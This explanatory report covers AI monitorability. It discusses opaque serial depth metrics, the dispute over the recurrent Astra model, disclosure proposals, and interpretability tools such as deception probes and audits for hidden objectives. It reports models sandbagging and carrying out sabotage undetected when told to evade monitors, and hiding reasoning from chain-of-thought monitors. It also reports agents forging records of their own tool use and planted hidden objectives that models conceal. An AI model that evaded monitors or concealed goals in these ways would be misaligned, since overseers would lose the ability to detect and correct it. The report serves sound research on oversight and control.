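A long chain of thought requires running the model thousands of times, so the whole process has a very large circuit depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat some points in the process as readable, including the input and output tokens. **Opaque serial depth** is the greatest circuit depth between one readable point and the readable points that feed into it. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of the computation that produces a single token.

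Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that "readable" has no precise definition, so somebody has to decide which points qualify. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, and considering what training rewarded. If a model learned to produce human-like text there, its words probably have roughly their usual meaning, although this is less certain after heavy training for other goals.

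Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The algorithm works backwards from each readable point:

1. Take the operation that produced the current value and add its depth. An operation that combines *n* numbers, such as a sum, costs log₂ *n*, rounded up.
2. Follow each of its inputs back in the same way and keep the largest total.
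3. Stop at the next readable point.

The paper's example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
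| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Whole network** | | | | **9** |

The same rules apply to real models. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, the upper bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ *T* is 15, so the bound is 4,370 + 8 × 15 = 4,490. Gemma 3 27B has roughly 27 times as many weights, but its bound is 11,662, only about 2.6 times as large, because most of the additional weights make each layer wider, and a wider layer does more work in parallel.

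An upper bound can support some claims about what a model cannot do that no behavioural test could establish. If the tokens are readable, Gemma 3 1B cannot perform a chain of more than 4,490 of these operations between one token and the next, whatever the prompt. The bound limits how many unread steps in a row the model could use to pursue a hidden objective, but it does not show whether the model has one.

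Comparing two upper bounds is less safe. If one model has a bound of 4,000 and another 6,000, the second may have a shallower circuit that nobody has found yet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates bounds automatically, in seconds instead of hours. Its results for the Gemma 3 models are 27 to 29 per cent higher than their hand calculations, partly because it sometimes counts an addition as a separate step when it could be part of a larger sum. A developer that compared its own hand-calculated figure with a competitor's automatic one would therefore gain an advantage of more than a quarter.

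### How the design changes the depth

The largest differences come from letting a model pass unreadable numbers from one step to the next. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that this is attractive because a transformer has to reduce a result of thousands of numbers to a word before it can continue. A design that skips the word could keep more of the result. Researchers informally call such unwritten reasoning "neuralese".

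Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived growth rates for several designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the length of the list of activations for each token, and *T* is the number of tokens. The last column uses *L* = 50, *D* = 4,096 and *T* = 131,072 and leaves out constant factors, so only large differences between its values are meaningful.

| Design | Growth of opaque depth | Illustration |
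|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds activations back as the next "thought" | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) × number of thoughts | 1.45 million for 1,000 thoughts |
| Persistent opaque memory, which stores activations between uses | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | Grows each time the model reads and rewrites it |

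The calculation of opaque serial depth assumes that people cannot read latent thoughts. If researchers learned to translate them reliably, the depth would fall to that of an ordinary transformer, even though the model had not changed.

Recurrence does not always give a model high opaque serial depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Mamba, a recurrent design, usually processes tokens one after another, but an equivalent parallel calculation exists with only moderately greater depth. The metric depends on the shallowest way to compute the function, which may differ from how a supplier runs the model.

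### Redwood's version of the metric

Sheffield and colleagues wrote their paper at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They wanted a measure that a developer could settle before training, so they replaced the vague requirement that a point be readable with conditions on how the developer builds and trains the model. A point counts as **natural-language-rooted** under these conditions:

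- Its outputs began as imitations of material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model has not acquired new outputs without human meanings, such as invented symbols or raw activations.
- The developer has not modified the model to treat the outputs as another type of data, for example as an encoding of its activations.

They clarify that training must not adjust the tokens themselves by tiny amounts to make them more useful to later layers. The **NLS depth** ("natural-language-rooted node-separated depth") is the longest path between natural-language-rooted points. They allow a circuit at most 10²⁶ gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which makes it more powerful than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates.

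Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. This comes from 22 blocks that use only nearby text, with a depth of 73 each, four blocks that use the whole text, with a depth of 79 each, and 32 further steps to choose the next token. The original definition gave 4,490 for the same model. A regulator who compared one developer's NLS depth with another's figure under the original definition could therefore misjudge the models' relative depth by more than a factor of two.

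A standard transformer has an NLS depth of roughly *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width, *S* is the length of the text and the logarithms are rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers and a width of 1,152, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed count. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, while doubling the width would add only four steps per layer.

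By design, NLS depth does not reflect ordinary training done after the model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning might turn a chain of thought into gibberish, or teach the model to leave out incriminating remarks, without changing the figure. A developer could also train a model to combine several written steps into the computation of one token, which would make its reasoning less visible at the same depth. A low figure means only that a long sequence of reasoning has to pass through tokens. Another test is needed to show whether people can understand those tokens. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they know of no way to predict before training whether the text will stay legible.

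They are also concerned about models trained on the outputs of a much deeper model. Such a model might pick up a skill it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Its own NLS depth would not show this, so they want developers to disclose this training separately.

### What the open-weight models show

In Sheffield and colleagues' survey of open-weight models, NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights, the ones a model uses for each token. If developers scale weights and training data together, depth rises with about the eighth root of training compute. Compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22,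 each year and double in roughly three and a half years.

Depth therefore measures something that compute does not. A developer could increase compute a hundredfold within the standard design and raise depth by less than a factor of two, while adding a latent chain of thought of 1,000 steps would raise depth about a thousandfold.

Two models have unusually high depth for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two repeated normalisations in each of its 61 layers, and each contributes about 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. Each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly support complicated reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3's depth comes from a recurrent form of attention, which they find somewhat concerning. A reader could not tell from the depth figures alone which case is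 harmless. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a developer could justify an exception by disclosing how much computation and how many learned weights such a component uses, but an expert would have to judge each exception.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with **recurrent depth**, also called a looped transformer. In this design, a token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model produces the next token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A looped model can still write a readable chain of thought, but it does more computation between tokens that is not written out as text. The article therefore goes too far in suggesting that such a model writes nothing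 readable before its final answer.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, as calling the report, if true, possibly "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation graph of its leading models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

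This is an architecture-level metric used as public evidence of safety. It ruled out the worst fear, that the model reasons at length in its activations, because such a model would be far deeper than twice GPT-4. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reasonably argues that a block of 32 layers run twice is not inherently harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Its author guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

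OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the statement's factor of two into an absolute depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Even a doubling in a single release would equal more than three years of growth at the rate for open models.

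Greenblatt objected that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and be able to raise it with little or no further training. An experimental looped model called Huginn, trained with up to 32 loops, worked with 64. Other looped models became unreliable beyond the number they had trained with, according to a literature survey that the same post's author asked a language model to compile. Larger looped models have also tended to use fewer loops, and the largest one listed used only two. More loops may therefore not be worth the extra computation, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this is true of Astra.

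The number of loops may not determine the depth. Sheffield and colleagues describe a looped design in which a late pass over one token stores results that an early pass over the next token can read. Information then moves back down the layers without becoming text, so the depth grows with every token, however few loops the model uses. Pachocki's statement excludes this design only if he meant the depth of an entire answer.

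### Astra without written reasoning

An outside tester gave several models long chains of simple arithmetic without letting them write out their reasoning. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4, before it got half the answers wrong. The tester then found that Astra sometimes predicted the result through statistical shortcuts. On new versions of the task that blocked the obvious shortcuts, all the models did worse, but Astra still led the others by roughly a factor of three.

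This does not contradict Pachocki. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without a chain of thought. By that estimate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, it comes from different tasks, and loops probably add less than new layers. Still, it suggests that a small increase in depth could have a large effect, so "within a factor of two" may be accurate but not very reassuring.

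Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, has asked specialists in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. So far they agree that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. The theoretical results contrast shallow circuits with much deeper ones, and do not establish a depth below which a model cannot plan something harmful.

OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had earlier reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.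 OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI adds that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment evaluations, so the monitoring results concern what Astra could conceal if it tried.

The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline. In an essay published three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave these causes:

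- Models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which can put pressure on the reasoning too.
- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

None of the three is an architectural change. But greater depth would also make a model more capable without written reasoning, so that ability alone doesn't show whether greater depth or one of the three produced it. OpenAI could separate these causes by training otherwise similar models with different numbers of loops and comparing their monitorability, but outsiders would need to see the results. Sheffield and colleagues, writing after the system card appeared, consider the cause unclear and think greater depth may have contributed significantly.

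### Limit the architecture, measure the result, or both

Several critics worried less about Astra than about developers who might follow OpenAI's example and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that preventing this would take detailed technical specifications as well as political will. Researchers disagree about what such specifications should restrict.

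The online debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* opens with a proposal based on results. Developers could use a model internally only if testers, doing their best to help it succeed, could not get it to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability method that the developer uses in practice. A company could adopt any architecture as long as its monitor still caught the sabotage. A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to read.

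One objection is that the test comes too late. By then, the company has paid for the training run and wants to use the model, so its staff will argue about whether the testers pushed the model too hard or whether a small repair is enough. Undoing an architectural choice means retraining the model. The tests also cover only the kinds of sabotage that somebody thought to include, while a readable chain of thought can reveal problems nobody was looking for. On this view, companies should also commit not to train models with unreadable reasoning.

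The proposal's defender answers that companies are easier to persuade to abandon a design once there is evidence of harm. This is plausible if monitorability is lost suddenly, but the reply describes a slower loss. A new architecture might make almost no difference at first, then allow unwritten reasoning to improve faster with each generation. The evidence might take several generations to become clear, and by then the company could depend on the design.

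The case of Astra supports using both a depth limit and tests of monitorability. A rule that allowed up to twice the depth of GPT-4 would have permitted Astra, although OpenAI's tests found a decline in monitorability. Those tests required a trained model, so OpenAI could not have used them to find the decline before it built Astra. A depth limit would be most useful for stopping very large changes early, such as latent chains of thought. Tests of monitorability are needed for gradual changes that a depth limit does not detect.

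### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

Binding commitments need agreement on limits, which does not exist yet, so Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for information first. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only in its own research. Reporting only on released models could miss a new architecture until the company had invested heavily in it.

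Companies would disclose three kinds of information:

| Subject | What the company reports | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The rough distribution of opaque serial depth across its models, and whether agents exchange activations | Verify the report, possibly through interviews and a channel for whistleblowers |
| Monitorability | Its evidence on how architecture and training affect it | Review unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish findings |
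| Policy | Which designs it considers risky, what evidence would clear them and how it weighs performance against monitorability | Assess whether the company complies |

Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of the depth of an open-weight model, calculated by the same method. For example, a company whose secret model has an NLS depth of 3,908 would report "twice Gemma 3 1B" without revealing the model's layer count or width. The unit is meaningful because anyone could repeat the calculation for Gemma, but outsiders would still need a way to check the developer's own figure.

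For monitorability, the proposal describes tests in which a model has an ordinary main task and a secret harmful one. Testers first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then look for better prompts, and finally train it to succeed. A model that fails only at the first level may be holding back. Companies could also report how much a new method improves a model's ability to work without a chain of thought, compared with its overall ability. This measure is closer than opaque serial depth to what people fear, but it depends on how well testers draw out the ability.

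Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must already submit part of this reporting to the EU's AI Office, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). They must give the office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, including five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples would help someone check how an evaluator scored a test, but would reveal little about reasoning that never became text. TNW also notes that the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, by about forty researchers including Pachocki, asked developers to publish their results and methods.

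### Comparing deployments A, B and C

Both metrics avoid some of the problems that make test scores hard to compare, because neither requires running a test that the model could recognise. They still have mixed results on the four tests of comparability.

| Test | Training compute | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Same property | Yes, if developers count the same training stages | Mostly, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure includes steps that could not support complicated reasoning |
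| Same scale | Yes | Only under one definition and with equally careful calculations |
| Matched configuration | The same for A, B and C | Depends on loops, memory and, slightly, the length of the text |
| Equal risk | No | No |

Deployment C keeps the original compute figure even though its weights have been rounded. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company modifying a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and rounding uses a tiny fraction of that.

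To estimate depth, suppose the model is a standard transformer with 60 layers and a width of 8,192. If deployment A allows texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the approximate formula gives an NLS depth of 60 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 4,920. If deployment B allows 131,072 tokens, it gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160, about 5 per cent more. The agent's notes add nothing to the depth, even after months of use, because they are text. If the developer replaced them with stored activations to save time, a chain of memories that passed through the model 100 times would have a depth of about 516,000. The weights and tools would be the same, and a customer might not notice the change.

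Compression does not change the depth of deployment C, because the definition of NLS depth ignores differences in rounding. The customer's control over the configuration is more of a problem. If the model were a looped transformer, a customer with the weights could increase the number of loops from two to eight. This would make the looped part four times as deep, and the developer's certificate would no longer describe the model in use.

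Two deployments with the same opaque serial depth can carry different risks, even when their configurations match. Deployment B could delete the wrong file without a long secret plan, whereas the chat service cannot delete files at all. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack, in which agents forged records of their own tool use. An agent that can forge these records may need only enough unread reasoning to gain some unmonitored time, which it could use for the rest of its planning.

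The developer of deployment B could still usefully certify that the agent's NLS depth is at most 2.7 times that of Gemma 3 1B by the same method, that it makes one pass through its layers for each token, and that it stores its memories only as text. The certificate would have to lapse if the developer added loops or opaque memory, and it would need separate evidence that people can understand what the agent writes.

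## Internal-state metrics: probes, interventions and what they have shown

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model can compute without writing anything down, but two models with the same depth may compute very different things. To find out what a particular model is doing, researchers have to measure its activations, or change them and observe the effect. This work is part of **mechanistic interpretability**, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Probes became popular in the field between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as sentence length or grammatical category. Developers now also run probes in some products to detect misuse.

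### Fitting a probe and checking what it reads

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes of the form *w·a + b* to recognise harmful requests in four base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had training as assistants. The procedure had four steps:

1. Take 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words. One of them asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person.
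2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activations at every layer, averaged over the last eight tokens.
3. Set aside one of eight groups of related prompts. Use the other seven to choose a layer and to fit *w* and *b*.
4. Score the prompts in the remaining group, repeat for each group, and average the AUROCs.

The probes' averages for the four models ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompts reached 0.728, so the probes were detecting more than alarming words. Their advantage was smaller on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where they scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes also flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, so they had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm.

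To use a probe as a monitor, an operator also needs a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Tsatsos set one that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts but only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A certificate that gave only the AUROC would not show this difference. The share of cases caught at a stated rate of false alarms is more informative, provided that the test prompts resemble those the model receives in use.

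### Testing cause with activation patching

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. **Activation patching** tests whether it does by changing the activations. The evaluator takes two prompts with different right answers, such as one saying that an agency *must* publish a report and another saying that it *may*. She runs the model on both, then runs the second prompt again, replacing the activations at one layer and token with those from the first prompt. If the answer moves towards the right answer for the first prompt, those activations influence the answer.

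The result is called **recovery**. Let *m* be the margin by which the model prefers the first prompt's answer. Recovery is (*m*_patched − *m*_second)/(*m*_first − *m*_second), so it is 0 if the patch left the margin unchanged and 1 if the patch raised it to its value on the first prompt. If the margin is 4 on the first prompt, −1 on the second and 0 after patching, recovery is 0.2.

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, obtained a result of about this size in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. On questions about the force of a rule, mean recovery at the last token of the prompt was 0.197 at layer 7 and 0.143 at layer 8, above a threshold of 0.094 for a genuine effect. The 95 per cent interval for layer 7 was wide (0.03 to 0.40). On questions about who held authority, no layer passed. When Yoo changed the framing of the prompt, the effect on questions about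 the force of a rule disappeared. A certificate based on this patching result would have to specify the wording of the prompt.

Patching is also better at confirming a cause than at ruling one out. If two parts of a model do the same job, replacing the activity of one may not change the output, because the other compensates. An evaluator who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

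### Sparse autoencoders and comparisons over training

Probes and patching both require the evaluator to know what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small additional network trained to find recurring patterns in activations without labels. It is needed because models can represent more concepts than they have activations per token, so each activation helps represent several concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

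The autoencoder converts an activation list *a* into a much longer list *f*, whose entries are mostly zero, and then rebuilds *a* from *f*. Training typically minimises ‖*a* − *Df*‖² + *λ*Σ*fᵢ*, where the columns of *D* are patterns called features and *λ* sets the penalty for using many at once. The entries of *f* give the strength of each feature for a given text. Researchers then examine the texts that activate a feature strongly and give it a label, such as "legal obligation", as a hypothesis about what it represents.

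An autoencoder's quality is also commonly measured by how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. Tsatsos cites an experiment on Mistral-7B in which an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat version's performance, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat version itself. But a good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features. Seth and Sankarapu summarise studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and sometimes no better than random baselines. *The Open Box Fallacy* adds that prompting and fine-tuning have outperformed sparse autoencoders on benchmarks for steering a model's behaviour.

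A **before/after-training comparison** repeats one of these measurements at two stages of training and reports the change. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to use it alongside a probe and a patching result. A developer that claims safety training taught a model to refuse certain requests should be able to show that the relevant direction or mechanism first appeared during that training. Agreement among the three methods would be less likely to occur by accident than a high score on one.

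In Tsatsos's experiments, probes fitted to the chat models scored only 0.016 to 0.052 higher than those fitted to the corresponding base models. The size of this difference matters because it shows that most of what the probes used to recognise harmful requests was already present before the models became assistants. Tsatsos did not measure refusals, so the experiments do not establish when the models learned to refuse such requests.

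A change in direction is even harder to interpret. Tsatsos compared the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each base model and its successors, and found that it had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the successors made by **distillation**, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, 38 directions unrelated to safety rotated by comparable amounts. A reported 30-degree shift in safety-relevant activity would therefore be weak evidence about a model's safety.

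### What deception probes detect

The most impressive results for probes are in detecting deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained in 2025 with linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, these probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

The usefulness of such a probe depends on how common deception is. Suppose a model gives a million answers and one in 1,000 is deceptive. The probe would catch between 950 and 990 of the 1,000 deceptive answers, but it would also flag 9,990 honest ones, or 1 per cent of the 999,000. More than nine in ten flagged answers would be honest, so a flag could not be treated as proof of deception. The probe could still reduce the number of answers for human review from a million to about 11,000.

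The probe must also detect the kinds of deception that occur in use. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, built three datasets of 2,000 examples each, half honest and half deceptive. In one, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions falsely. In another, the model played a deceptive character. The third came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe. Kumar fitted probes to four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on new examples from its own dataset, but most did badly on the other datasets. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model.

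| Probe trained on | Instructed lies | Deceptive roleplay | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Deceptive roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 is worse than chance, because the probe usually gives honest answers higher scores than dishonest ones. Reversing its verdicts would raise the figure to 0.85, but an evaluator could not know in advance to do this. In the model with 12 billion weights, the same combination of training and test data gave 0.75 without reversal. Kumar also tried moving the probes to the layers that worked best for the new data, which did not help.

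Even a perfect score within one dataset may not show that a probe detects lying. In 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model had ignored the instruction to deceive and told the truth. The probes scored these answers as highly as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model. They may have detected an intention to deceive, but they may equally have detected the instruction in the prompt. A deployed model that deceived its users for reasons of its own would have no such instruction in its prompt.

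Developers can prevent some probe failures by collecting more varied training data. When Kumar had the models answer in eight unusual styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot, the largest model's probe performed no better than chance. After training on four of the styles, the probe averaged 0.983 on the other four, so the original failure came from narrow training data. This remedy works only for variation that someone anticipates, and models can also be trained in ways that make probes less reliable.

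### Finding hidden objectives

Auditors who do not know what a model is hiding cannot simply train a probe for it. In a blind auditing game in 2025, one side gave a model a hidden objective and teams of auditors tried to discover it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did substantially better than the team that had no access to the training data. This supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much looking inside the model helped, because the teams also differed in what data they could see. Training data that taught the objective would be a strong clue.

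In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons easier to repeat. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent then investigates each model with tools the researchers choose, so they can change the tools while keeping the models and the agent the same.

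The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. An auditor with black-box access could use them too, because they work through outputs. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made auditing harder. Even with full access to a model's weights, an auditor may miss planted behaviour, and a success rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour may be a poor guide to behaviours that arise by accident.

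### From internal evidence to a decision

Information that an auditor finds inside a model may have little connection with what the model does. *The Open Box Fallacy* reports a clinical study by Basu and colleagues in which the model's internal representations revealed hazards more often than its answers did, a gap of 53 percentage points. Recognising a dangerous symptom internally does not help the patient if the model's answer leaves it out. The size of the gap depends on the measures, because an evaluator can lower a probe's threshold to catch more hazards, which also produces more false alarms. But a gap this large is a good reason not to certify a medical assistant on its internal representations alone.

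The internal measurements that developers publish also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's measurement of internal test recognition on SWE-bench Verified shows how often a representation appeared, but not how often it changed the model's behaviour.

Yoo tested how giving internal evidence to the writer of an audit report, in this case a language model, affects the report. Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, interpreted 60 passages from laws and policies on AI, writing a report on each under ten conditions, for a total of 600 reports. It always had the passage and the same instructions, and only the additional evidence varied. The internal evidence described how another model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage, and included labelled features from sparse autoencoders. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5 against answers they had written without seeing the reports.

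| Additional evidence | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone looked better documented, with 10.1 citations each instead of 3.9, but their claims had less support in the passage. Combining the two kinds of evidence produced the most useful reports. The combined evidence also contained about seven times as many items as the quotations and notes alone, so the improvement may have come from the quantity or variety of the material.

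The most worrying result came when Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from the wrong passage. The auditor cited it 9.7 times per report, almost as often as evidence from the right passage. In 39 of the 60 reports, reviewers rated the conclusions as largely correct but the misuse of evidence as severe, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions would have had no reason to suspect the citations.

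The auditor in this experiment was a small model, and the question was about the meaning of a text that anybody could read. Internal evidence should matter more when the question is what the audited model might do. The same failure could still occur there, and it would be harder to notice without a text to check against. Certifying bodies could guard against it by occasionally inserting irrelevant internal evidence and seeing whether their auditors object.

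### Estimating rare outputs from activations

Activations may also help with rare failures, which behavioural testing needs a very large number of runs to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how likely small transformers, with one, two and four layers, were to produce particular tokens when given random inputs of a specified kind. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which the rarest tokens would almost certainly never appear.

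One activation-based method estimates how likely a model is to produce a particular token. It records the activations just before the model chooses a token, splits each sample's activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which they may not.

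This method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. Here, importance sampling meant searching for inputs that produce the token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because a search can fail completely. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A method that needs no example of a failure could in principle detect a model that misbehaves only on inputs nobody can find.

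Later work on the same models changes the ranking. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule cannot handle zeros, so they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. The later paper scores the zeros directly and introduces another activation-based method, which moves step by step towards activations that produce the token and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, the new method beats all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's method performs best when underestimates count much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

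A certifying body would probably prefer the cautious estimate, since underestimating the risk of a catastrophic failure is worse than overestimating it. The choice is theoretical for now, because nobody has used either method to estimate how often an agent will, for example, delete a customer's files. The largest of these models had four layers, the inputs were mostly random strings of tokens, and the "failure" was the output of a single token.

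### Why equal probe scores need not mean equal risk

A probe's coefficients are tied to the neurons of one model, even though AUROC puts all probes' results on the same scale from 0 to 1. For example, if a probe has the coefficients (2, −1) and *b* = 0, and a model's activations for some answer are (3, 1), the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Swapping the two neurons and all their connections leaves the model's function unchanged, but the activations for that answer become (1, 3), and the old probe gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. The change of sign reverses the probe's classification of the answer. Two models trained separately have no shared order of neurons, so each normally needs its own probe.

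Like a choice of coordinates, an explanation of a mechanism is not unique. Consider a network with inputs *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + *y*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1). Its output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. One researcher could say that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. Another could say that it checks whether at least one input is on (*h*₁ − *h*₂) and subtracts the case where both are (*h*₂). Both accounts give the right output for every input and correctly predict the effect of changing the quantities they describe, so patching cannot show which is right. Larger networks allow more competing explanations. The problem arises in practice with sparse autoencoders, which can find different features in the same model when they are trained from different random seeds.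 Barez and colleagues list this among the method's known failures.

Two deception probes may measure different properties, since one may detect instructions to lie and the other statements that contradict the model's beliefs. Their raw scores have no common unit, and AUROC provides a common scale only for how well each probe ranks the examples in a particular test set. Changing the prompt or writing style can also alter the activations, so the configurations have to match for the probes to be comparable.

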